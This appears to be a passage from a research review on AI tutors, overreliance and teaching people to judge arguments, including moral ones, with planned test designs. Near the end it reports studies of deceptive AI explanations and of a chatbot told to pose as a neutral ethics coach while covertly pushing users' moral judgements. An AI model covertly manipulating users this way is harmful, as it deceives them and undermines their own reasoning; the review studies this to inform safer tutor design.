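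Rani and colleagues also found that people did somewhat better at spotting fake items alone after conversations in which the chatbot asked more guiding questions (a correlation of 0.29), although they did no better during those conversations. This fits the case for Socratic tutoring. But guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with accuracy before the conversations. Rani and colleagues read this as possible learning over the month, but perhaps the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

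### An explanation without an answer

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, came closer to finding a kind of AI help that teaches. They showed people pairs of meals and asked which had more of a nutrient such as fat. Each nutrition fact, for instance that avocados are high in fat, came up in three questions about different meals. The first question was a pretest, the second came with some kind of help, and the third tested what the person had learned.

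Each of three experiments compared one form of AI help with two conditions without AI. In one condition, people learned only whether their answer was right, and in the other they also read an explanation after answering. The table shows the average improvement from the first question to the third as a share of the improvement possible, so a person who rose from 50% to 67% would score 0.34.

| Form of AI help | With AI help | Right or wrong only, no AI | Explanation after answering, no AI |
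|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation only | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

All three forms of AI help improved people's answers while they had it, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them anything measurable. Gajos and Mamykina repeated that experiment with new participants and got the same result. People who read that avocados are high in fat still had to work out which of the two meals the fact favoured, a step they could skip when the AI also named the meal.

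The middle row counts against commit-first designs. These participants recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, yet they learned no more than people who were told only "Correct" or "Not quite". Gajos and Mamykina had expected them to learn, and suggest that people may have simply accepted or rejected the AI's choice without combining its explanation with what they knew.

The experiments did not measure overreliance, because the AI was always right. The final questions came within minutes, so they did not test whether the learning lasted longer than that. The screen also drew more attention to the explanation when it showed no recommendation. People who scored high on Need for Cognition learned more from the explanation alone than low scorers did (0.39 against 0.26), so this design, too, may most help people who already enjoy thinking.

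A tutor that teaches argument could imitate the successful version by supplying a relevant fact without saying whether the argument holds up. For the library argument, it might say that richer towns tend to have more libraries and less crime, then ask whether the argument still works. This takes some care because many explanations of a flaw, such as "The argument ignores wealth", also tell the learner that the argument fails, which is what the learner was supposed to decide.

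### Learning more and relying just as much

Explanations can also teach by addressing the learner's likely mistake. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had 628 people choose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, was a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed the benefits of the AI's choice, pilates. In the contrastive version, participants read that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

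Everyone judged five characters alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then another five alone. The simulated AI was right about ten of the 14. Three groups received contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with an alternative. In the first group, the alternative was the likely mistake, as predicted by a model trained on other people's answers. In the second, the software picked the alternative at random. In the third, participants answered first, and the AI compared its choice with theirs.

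| | Unaided score afterwards | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | n/a |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a likely mistake | 47% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the person's own answer | 43% | 59% |

The unaided scores are adjusted for how well people did at the start. People who saw the contrast with a likely mistake scored significantly higher than those who saw ordinary explanations (by 0.35 standard deviations), but they followed just as many of the AI's wrong recommendations. The unaided score of people who answered first was not reliably different from either group's, and answering first did not reduce overreliance either. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the explanation of why the person's own choice was worse may have been persuasive enough to cancel the usual benefit of answering first.

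Two details make the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers removed very low scorers only from the groups with AI, which may exaggerate those groups' advantage over the group without it. This exclusion does not bias the comparison between kinds of explanation in the same way. When the AI was wrong, the alternative it offered was also wrong, so a participant who rejected the recommendation still had to find the right exercise among the other five.

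A design can therefore improve learning or reduce overreliance without doing both. In the 2021 meal experiment, forcing designs that included answering first reduced overreliance, but answering first taught people nothing in Gajos and Mamykina's experiment. Contrastive explanations taught people about exercise but didn't change their overreliance. These findings come from different tasks, so they don't prove that any single design always has one effect without the other.

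People in the exercise task also had a good reason to keep deferring to the AI, because even after the most effective practice they got only 47% right alone, while the AI had been right 71% of the time. A teacher who wants students to know more and to question the AI has to measure both.

### Giving up sooner

A learner who knows how to find a flaw still has to keep looking long enough to find it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether help from AI makes people give up. In three experiments, some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems, which they could skip without penalty.

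| Final three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used AI solved fewer problems in all three experiments. Roughly half of the shortfall came from skipping more problems and the rest from wrong answers, though the difference in skipping was not significant in the second experiment.

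The second of the two fractions experiments is more trustworthy. In the first, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only six of the 191 with AI. Weak participants could stay in the AI group by copying the AI's answers. In the second, the researchers used a pretest to decide whom to exclude, and the gap between the groups in solving problems shrank from 17 points to 6.

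How people used the AI was also associated with how well they did later. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people with no AI. The groups had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

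Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make ordinary effort feel slow, and that people who never struggle don't find out what they can do. They tested neither explanation. They also assessed people only right after removing the AI, so the effect might wear off by the next day.

A larger experiment on fractions did not find a reliable loss. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested 704 people. Unaided scores averaged 62% after practice with AI and 65% after practice without it. The uncertainty is wide enough to allow for a loss like the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. The assistant was also different, because it gave only guidance unless the user explicitly asked for the answer, and fewer than 40% of people in the plain AI group ever asked for it.

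Maier and colleagues also tested short messages about how people were using the AI. After each problem, a message described what help the person had asked for and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. It did not tell them to ask for less help. People who got these messages asked for fewer complete answers and averaged about 66% on the unaided test, compared with 60% for those who had AI without the messages. The evidence for this benefit is modest because the 95% interval just includes no effect. Even with the messages, people scored only about as well as those who practised without AI.

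Awarding fewer points for answers obtained with more help reduced how often people used the assistant, but did not reliably reduce requests for complete answers or raise test scores. Maier and colleagues think the points discouraged people from asking for any kind of help, while the messages helped them choose what to ask for. A tutor for arguments could try similar messages, such as telling a learner that they accepted 10 of the last 12 arguments and named a premise in only 2.

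### What remains after a few days

The few studies with delayed tests have conflicting results. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, and randomly chose which students could use AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students who could use AI scored 7.2 points higher than those who couldn't. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays without AI.

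*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports the reverse among 55 programming students. On a quiz about the work they had just submitted, students without AI scored 53% and those with AI scored 41%, and the gap was the same 48 hours later. The students with AI had learned less from the work, but they forgot no faster.

Time may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same time limit, and on average the groups spent about the same amount of time learning. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. But on one of the programming tasks, students without AI worked for 11.4 minutes and those with it for 5.9. Students who finish an assignment faster may also spend less time learning from it.

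How students used AI may also matter. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains lasted for students who used it as a tutor and faded for those who mainly had it write for them. But if about half of the 211 students had access to AI, the published percentages imply that the second group had only about seven students.

These delayed tests covered facts, essays and code. A student can remember how gene editing works for a week and still accept a bad argument about whether to allow it.

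### Arguments on a new subject

Educators have long hoped that thinking skills learned in one subject would carry over to others. AFT's *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* says that nineteenth-century schools taught Latin and geometry partly because these subjects were supposed to make students logical. The psychologist Edward Thorndike compared students' test scores in autumn and spring, and found that those who had taken such courses gained no more than other students.

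Direct teaching of critical thinking does better. A 2015 meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, summarised by TUM Clearinghouse (2023), found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of an untrained class to about the 62nd percentile. Teaching that combined realistic problems, dialogue and mentoring had an average effect of 0.57, which is encouraging for tutors that hold a conversation. These figures come from tests of critical thinking, so they don't measure how well students would judge arguments in a subject the lessons didn't cover.

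*Easier Said Than Taught*, a review of critical thinking in higher education, finds that teaching within a subject helps students solve similar problems (*near transfer*), but that applying the skill to unfamiliar situations (*far transfer*) is hard to achieve. For a student trained on the library argument, near transfer might mean doubting that tablets raise grades just because schools with more tablets get better results. Far transfer might mean noticing, in a history essay, that the only surviving letters came from people rich enough to write them.

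Longer programmes may not make the skill last longer. According to the meta-analysis *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), students' critical thinking improves substantially over a normal college education, but curriculum-wide efforts to improve it don't necessarily add long-term gains. A year-long test of a tutor would need a comparison group, because the students would probably improve without the tutor.

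Transfer can fail because students don't recognise that a principle applies, can't recall it, or can't use it on new material. Practice with a tutor does little to improve recognition, because the tutor tells students there is an argument to judge. Students are usually also asked to judge the argument in tests they take without the tutor. To check for recognition, researchers could put a flawed AI argument into an ordinary reading assignment a month later and ask students only to summarise the reading and say whether they would act on it. They could then count how many students object to the argument.

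## Training people to judge moral arguments

Hiding a flawed argument in a reading assignment only works if the researchers know it is flawed. Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and in ethics people disagree about which outputs are wrong. If an AI tutor argues that euthanasia should be legal and a learner accepts the argument, teachers will disagree about whether the learner made a mistake or showed good judgement.

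Many experiments avoid this problem by measuring whether people change their minds. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), ChatGPT's advice on whether to sacrifice one life to save five swayed people with or without a supporting argument. In the trolley experiment by Tamura and colleagues, people reversed judgements even though the researchers had told them the AI had not found their answers incorrect. Neither experiment can show whether people were right to change their minds.

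### Faults that both sides can recognise

People who disagree about euthanasia can still agree that a particular argument about it is bad. At least four kinds of fault don't depend on the reader's moral views:

- An invalid step, where the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons. "Cruelty is wrong, and this isn't cruel, so it isn't wrong" is invalid because an act can be wrong in other ways.
- Equivocation, where a key word changes its meaning partway through.
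- A false factual premise, such as the claim that no country allows euthanasia.
- An ignored counterexample, where the argument relies on a general rule that fails in a case its author would accept. Someone who argues from "lying is always wrong" but would lie to a murderer about where a victim is hiding has this problem.

The last kind needs care, because a few people really would tell the murderer the truth. For them the case is no counterexample.

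Researchers cannot score a contested moral premise in the same way. Thoughtful people disagree about the claim "People may end their own lives if they choose", so researchers cannot mark a learner wrong for accepting or rejecting it.

Researchers who evaluate the moral reasoning of AI models have had to make a similar distinction. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) uses only dilemmas in which no action is clearly preferable, and scores how well a model defends its verdict under questioning, not the verdict itself. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), an AI judge compares moral arguments partly by whether their premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. A teacher could mark learners on relevance and sufficiency fairly safely. Acceptability is harder to mark because it depends on disputed values as well as facts, and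 a teacher can mark only the factual errors.

### Planting a flaw on both sides

A test of moral reasoning could use planted flaws, as Tao and colleagues did with suggestions about data science. Each moral question would have a sound argument and a flawed copy that differs from it as little as possible, plus a second such pair for the opposite conclusion. "Sound" here can only mean free of the four faults above, since readers may still reject the moral premise.

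Suppose Anna is a millionaire, and the question is whether she has a moral duty to give any of her money away.

| | Anna has no duty to give | Anna has a duty to give |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Giving money away is optional, since no law requires it. Nobody has a moral duty to do what is optional. So Anna has no moral duty to give money away. | Anna owes part of her fortune to other people, since she could not have made it without them. Everyone has a moral duty to pay what they owe. So Anna has a moral duty to give money away. |
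| Sound | Giving money away is optional, since morality requires only that we harm nobody. Nobody has a moral duty to do what is optional. So Anna has no moral duty to give money away. | Anna owes part of her fortune to other people, since the rich are morally in debt to the poor. Everyone has a moral duty to pay what they owe. So Anna has a moral duty to give money away. |

The flawed argument on the left uses "optional" first to mean "not required by law" and then to mean "not required by morality". No law makes anyone keep a promise to visit a friend in hospital, but breaking the promise can still be wrong. The flawed argument on the right also changes the meaning of a word, in this case "owe". People say that they owe their success to a good teacher without meaning that they owe the teacher money.

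Each valid version changes only the reason in the first sentence, so that the key word keeps one meaning throughout. The two valid arguments reach opposite conclusions, so at least one must have a false premise. Which one does depends on what morality requires, and the test doesn't settle that.

A panel of people trained in analysing arguments would check every item before learners saw it. The panel should include some people who think that Anna must give and some who think she needn't. People rarely look for faults in an argument whose conclusion they like, so if they find one, it is probably real. A flawed item would stay in the test only if panel members on both sides found the planted fault, and a sound item only if neither side found a fault.

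The panel members don't need to be moral experts, which is an advantage because *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that nobody has settled whether moral expertise exists. But requiring agreement would exclude faults that experts dispute, so the test would cover the clearer mistakes and miss many subtle ones.

Learners would then answer two questions about each argument: "Apart from any moral claim you reject, is anything wrong with it?" and "Do you agree with the conclusion?" Only the first counts towards the score, while the second shows which side the learner is on.

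Learners get no credit for favouring one side. A learner who approves every argument for their own side and rejects the rest would accept half of the sound arguments and half of the flawed ones, which gives a d′ of zero.

### One argument, four designs

Suppose a learner called Ben thinks people may do what they like with their money. An AI tutor gives him a flawed argument that giving is optional.

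In a commit-first design, Ben gives his verdict before the tutor explains anything. He writes "sound" because he agrees with the conclusion. The tutor then explains that the meaning of "optional" changes during the argument, and Ben can revise his verdict. But he may defend it instead, particularly since he already held the conclusion. A classmate who thinks Anna should give might write "flawed" for the equally poor reason that rich people ought to be generous.

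If Ben has to write an objection, he must find something to say against an argument he likes. He could submit "Some people would disagree," but a useful objection would be that no law requires him to keep his promises to friends either, so the fact that something is legally optional can't show that it is morally optional. He might also write that the argument assumes anything legal is morally fine. This identifies the same fault, but describes it as a bad hidden premise instead of a shift in meaning, and should earn full marks. The classmate is more likely to object that Anna could save lives, which is a reason to reject the conclusion but doesn't show what is wrong with the argument.

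A Socratic tutor would ask Ben what "optional" means in the first sentence. He says it means that no law requires it. The tutor then asks whether it means the same in the second sentence, and Ben notices that it doesn't. Because these questions point Ben to the word, the tutor also needs to ask them about the sound version, where the meaning stays the same. The tutor can also drift from examining the argument to trying to sway Ben about the conclusion, for example by asking how Anna could enjoy a yacht while children die of malaria.

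When the AI presents the counterargument, Ben reads the point about promises and has to say whether it defeats the argument. The tutor should mix in objections that fail, such as that Anna would feel happier if she gave. Ben will probably notice that this one fails, since it attacks his own side. The tutor also has to show him a bad objection to the argument that Anna owes her fortune to others, to find out whether he can spot one that he would like to succeed.

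### Which faults people notice

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one picture with a short description of a social situation, along with an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning clean and added one fault to the rest. Two annotators confirmed the intended fault in 95.8% of cases. Every situation appeared both with a verdict that matched the original dataset's label and with the opposite verdict, so the design is close to the one described above. The d′ values below are calculated from the published rates.

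| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | d′ against clean reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | n/a |
| Left out a key premise or step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradicted itself | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Included an invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions but missed three in five omissions. Invented details were fairly easy to catch here because people could compare the text with the picture. The experiment did not include equivocation, which may be closer to an omission than to a contradiction, since the "optional" argument lacks a reason to think that the law settles the moral question.

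Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", cut the odds of reporting an error by about 40% compared with neutral wording. This estimate combines responses to sound and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors in general, without making them worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

A related experiment tested explanations that argued for something false. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate how true they thought news headlines were, from 1 to 5. Participants could revise their ratings after seeing AI feedback, which was either a label alone ("true" or "false") or a label with an explanation written by GPT-3. A wrong label raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points, and a deceptive explanation added another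 0.3.

Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, so the headline's label would not follow even if everything in the explanation were true. People believed false headlines less after invalid explanations than after valid ones (β = −0.35, p = 0.02). Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot bad logic could protect them.

That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. There were 28 headlines with one deceptive explanation each, so the comparison probably rests on about seven explanations of each kind. The result for true headlines also doesn't fit well. The deceptive explanations for these argued *against* the headline, so if invalid explanations persuade less, people should have believed the headline more when the explanation was invalid. The estimate is in the opposite direction (β = −0.31), although it could easily be chance (p = 0.13). Perhaps a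 muddled explanation makes people doubt whatever headline it accompanies.

### Valid reasoning from a false premise

Valid explanations with a false premise are harder to resist because nothing in the text shows that the premise is false. Danry and colleagues describe an AI justifying the claim that making vaccines is the leading cause of the climate crisis. The AI names two processes that manufacturers really use and says that they produce large emissions. The conclusion would have some support if they did, and a reader can only find out that they don't by checking another source.

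A moral argument can be logically valid but rest on a false factual claim, as in this example: "It is wrong to support organisations that waste nearly all their money. Every charity wastes nearly all its money. So it would be wrong for Anna to give to charity." The conclusion follows from the premises, and most people would accept the moral premise. The second sentence is false, but a learner couldn't discover that by rereading the argument. A learner trained only to check whether conclusions follow might even trust this argument more after checking it.

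In the headline experiment, people who did well on puzzles that test reflection were not reliably less affected by deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation.

Learners may treat a factual claim as a matter of opinion when it appears next to a moral one. Before judging an argument, they could mark each premise as factual or moral and look up the factual ones. For example, a learner judging an argument that charities waste money would look up what charities spend, then use their own moral judgment to decide whether that spending is wasteful.

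### A Socratic assistant for ethics

Philosophers proposed using AI to help people with moral reasoning before chatbots were good enough to do it. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) distinguishes three ways AI might make people more moral.

Lara and Deckers use the term *exhaustive enhancement* for an approach in which the machine makes moral decisions and people obey. They object that people disagree about which moral theory the machine should follow, that it could make errors, and that moral progress would stop if nobody could challenge it. They also doubt that a computer can make moral judgements at all. In their example, a man who eats mussels is about to boil some unfamiliar animals that look like mussels when they speak to him. He might be moved to stop, whereas a computer would rely on the features its designers had specified.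 The example is dated, since a current language model would certainly react to the animals' speech. Their deeper claim is that moral judgement needs emotional sensitivity, and it isn't obvious that better software would provide it.

*Auxiliary enhancement* leaves the final decision to the user. In proposals by Savulescu and Maslen and by Giubilini and Savulescu, users tell the system which values they hold, and it recommends what those values imply. A Catholic, for instance, could choose an adviser set up by Catholic experts. Lara and Deckers think this leaves users too passive, because users can accept a recommendation without understanding how it follows from their values. If the machine broke down, they would be little better at moral reasoning than before. The system also doesn't prompt them to question their initial values.

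Their own proposal is an assistant that has no fixed list of values and works by asking questions. The user gives the first answer to a moral problem and makes the final decision, so the design combines commit-first with Socratic tutoring. In between, the assistant does several things:

- It checks whether the user's factual claims have evidence behind them.
- It asks what key words mean and points out other meanings.
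- It looks for faulty logic and for judgements that contradict each other.
- It tells the user about the main positions in ethics, and when a judgement departs a long way from common sense.
- It warns of conditions that impair judgement, such as hunger, noise or lack of sleep.
- It advises on how to carry out the decision.

The first three match faults that a planted-flaw test could score. One of the assistant's sample questions, "What do you mean with this word?", would give Ben a fair chance of catching the shift in "optional". Lara's *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* later developed the idea into a conversational bot called SocrAI. Both papers argue for a design without reporting a test of one.

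An obvious objection is that knowing what is right doesn't make people do it. Lara and Deckers reply that good arguments can change what people care about, and that people would trust a reliable machine more than a human partner. With such a machine, they write, "resisting the force of reason will be much more difficult". They count this as an advantage, but it should alarm anyone worried about overreliance, because people may find the assistant just as hard to resist when it is wrong.

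Other philosophers doubt that a neutral assistant can improve anyone's morals. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, discuss Klincewicz's objection that people who start with bad values might only become more consistent in following them. They think he overstates the problem, since consistency and good information can correct some mistakes. But they also note that consistency isn't always a virtue, and that emotions such as anger at injustice helped the American civil rights movement succeed.

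Volkman and Gabriels like the Socratic idea but think one assistant is too few, because people have made moral progress by arguing with others who see things differently. They propose several AI partners, each trained in a tradition such as Stoicism, Buddhism or Aristotle's ethics. This design gives up on the neutral tutor and makes each partner's commitments visible. Ben could ask the Stoic and Buddhist partners about Anna's money and compare their reasons, but he could also keep going back to whichever one agreed with him.

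Visible commitments may be safer than neutrality that users cannot check. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to act as a neutral ethics coach, but also to push people's ratings of an immoral act in a set direction without telling them. If people had judged the act leniently, the chatbot was to raise more serious considerations "through questions and comparisons, without judging the user". Users would find it hard to distinguish this coach from the assistant Lara and Deckers describe.

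### Experiments that scored the reasoning

Few experiments on AI and moral discussion score the quality of people's arguments. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025) scored those of 217 university students. In groups of three, they had ten minutes to discuss how a self-driving car should choose between its passenger and pedestrians. In some groups GPT-5 took the place of one student, either as a supportive teammate or as a contrarian who questioned what the others said. Only about a quarter of the students with an AI teammate realised that it was an AI.

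Trained coders recorded whether the speaker gave a reason for each claim or qualified it ("in some cases..."). Students with the supportive AI did one or both in 86% of their claims, compared with 76% in all-human groups, a modest effect (95% interval 1 to 18 points). Students with the contrarian AI, which acted somewhat like a devil's advocate, did so in 77% of their claims, so it had no detectable effect on this measure.

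The measure counts whether people gave reasons, not whether the reasons were good. For example, "Giving is optional, since no law requires it" would count as a claim with a reason. After the discussion, each student also justified a decision alone. These justifications were about equally complex in all three conditions, so there was no sign that the supportive AI's benefit lasted beyond the conversation, even a few minutes later on the same dilemma.

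A tutor that teaches people about bad arguments has had even less testing. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LFTutor, which discusses flawed passages from American presidential debates with learners. It divides what the learner says into a claim, the evidence for it and the assumption that connects them. Then it explains, asks for evidence, challenges the assumption or refutes the argument, depending on what is missing. Twenty people debated with both LFTutor and an ordinary chatbot, and rated LFTutor more helpful (4.15 against 3.35 out of 5). The study did not test whether the participants became better at spotting fallacies.

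LFTutor is also designed to hold its position. In conversations with simulated students, it did so 88% of the time, compared with 9% for a plain GPT-4o tutor. Firmness helps when the passage is flawed, and a tutor that gives in to any pushback is useless. But LFTutor's task is always to show that the passage is flawed, so a learner who correctly defended a sound moral argument would need a different tutor, one that could concede.

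### Blanket scepticism and one-sided skill

Practice in finding faults could make learners suspicious of every moral argument and lead them to conclude that morality is all opinion. It could also make them better at defending what they already believe, because a student who knows many fallacies can find one in almost any opposing argument.

Tests often cannot detect when someone is simply calling every argument fallacious. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) reports that emotional wording by AI made fallacies harder to detect. People in the study labelled about 87% of 1,000 arguments as fallacious. They could also answer "none", but the researchers had taken all the original arguments from a collection of fallacies, so someone who called everything fallacious would have seemed good at spotting fallacies.

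There is some psychological evidence for the second problem. Volkman and Gabriels describe experiments by Jonathan Haidt in which people condemned a taboo but apparently harmless act, looked for reasons afterwards, and often kept to their verdict even when every reason had failed. Practice in argument might only give such people better reasons for verdicts they have already reached. This is a particular concern with commit-first designs, which ask learners for a verdict at the start.

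Park and colleagues also found that people who agreed more with the AI's moral verdict were less likely to report an error in its reasoning (r = −0.29). They interpret this as a sign that agreement reduces scrutiny. It may, but noticing an error could also have led people to agree less, and participants answered the question about errors first. Asking people for their own verdict before showing them any reasoning would help separate the two explanations.

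Testing learners with matched arguments for both sides can reveal both problems. The table shows the shares of sound and flawed arguments that each of four imaginary learners accepts.

| Learner | Own side: sound / flawed | Other side: sound / flawed | d′, own side | d′, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects most things | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts only their own side | 90% / 90% | 10% / 10% | 0 | 0 |
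| Criticises only opponents well | 90% / 80% | 60% / 10% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Judges both sides alike | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The third learner's result is worrying because a d′ of 0.8, with both sides pooled, would look like progress if the learner began the course near zero. Only the separate figures for each side show that the learner uses nearly all of this skill to attack opponents. To calculate those figures, researchers would have to combine many learners' answers or give each learner dozens of arguments.

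This reply to the worry has limits. A learner can pass the test and still treat contested premises unfairly, by demanding proof of every moral claim on the other side and none on their own. Graders cannot use an answer key to mark this as an error. Learners must also examine every argument in the test, while in ordinary life they choose which ones to examine. Researchers could measure that choice by letting learners check only five of 20 arguments and counting how many of the five support their own view.

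Detecting one-sided skill doesn't correct it, but students could practise on the same materials. After learning which side a student is on, a tutor could have the student mostly criticise arguments for that side, including some sound ones so that the student sometimes has to report finding no fault. Ben would spend the lesson on arguments that Anna may keep her money, and his classmate on arguments that she may not.
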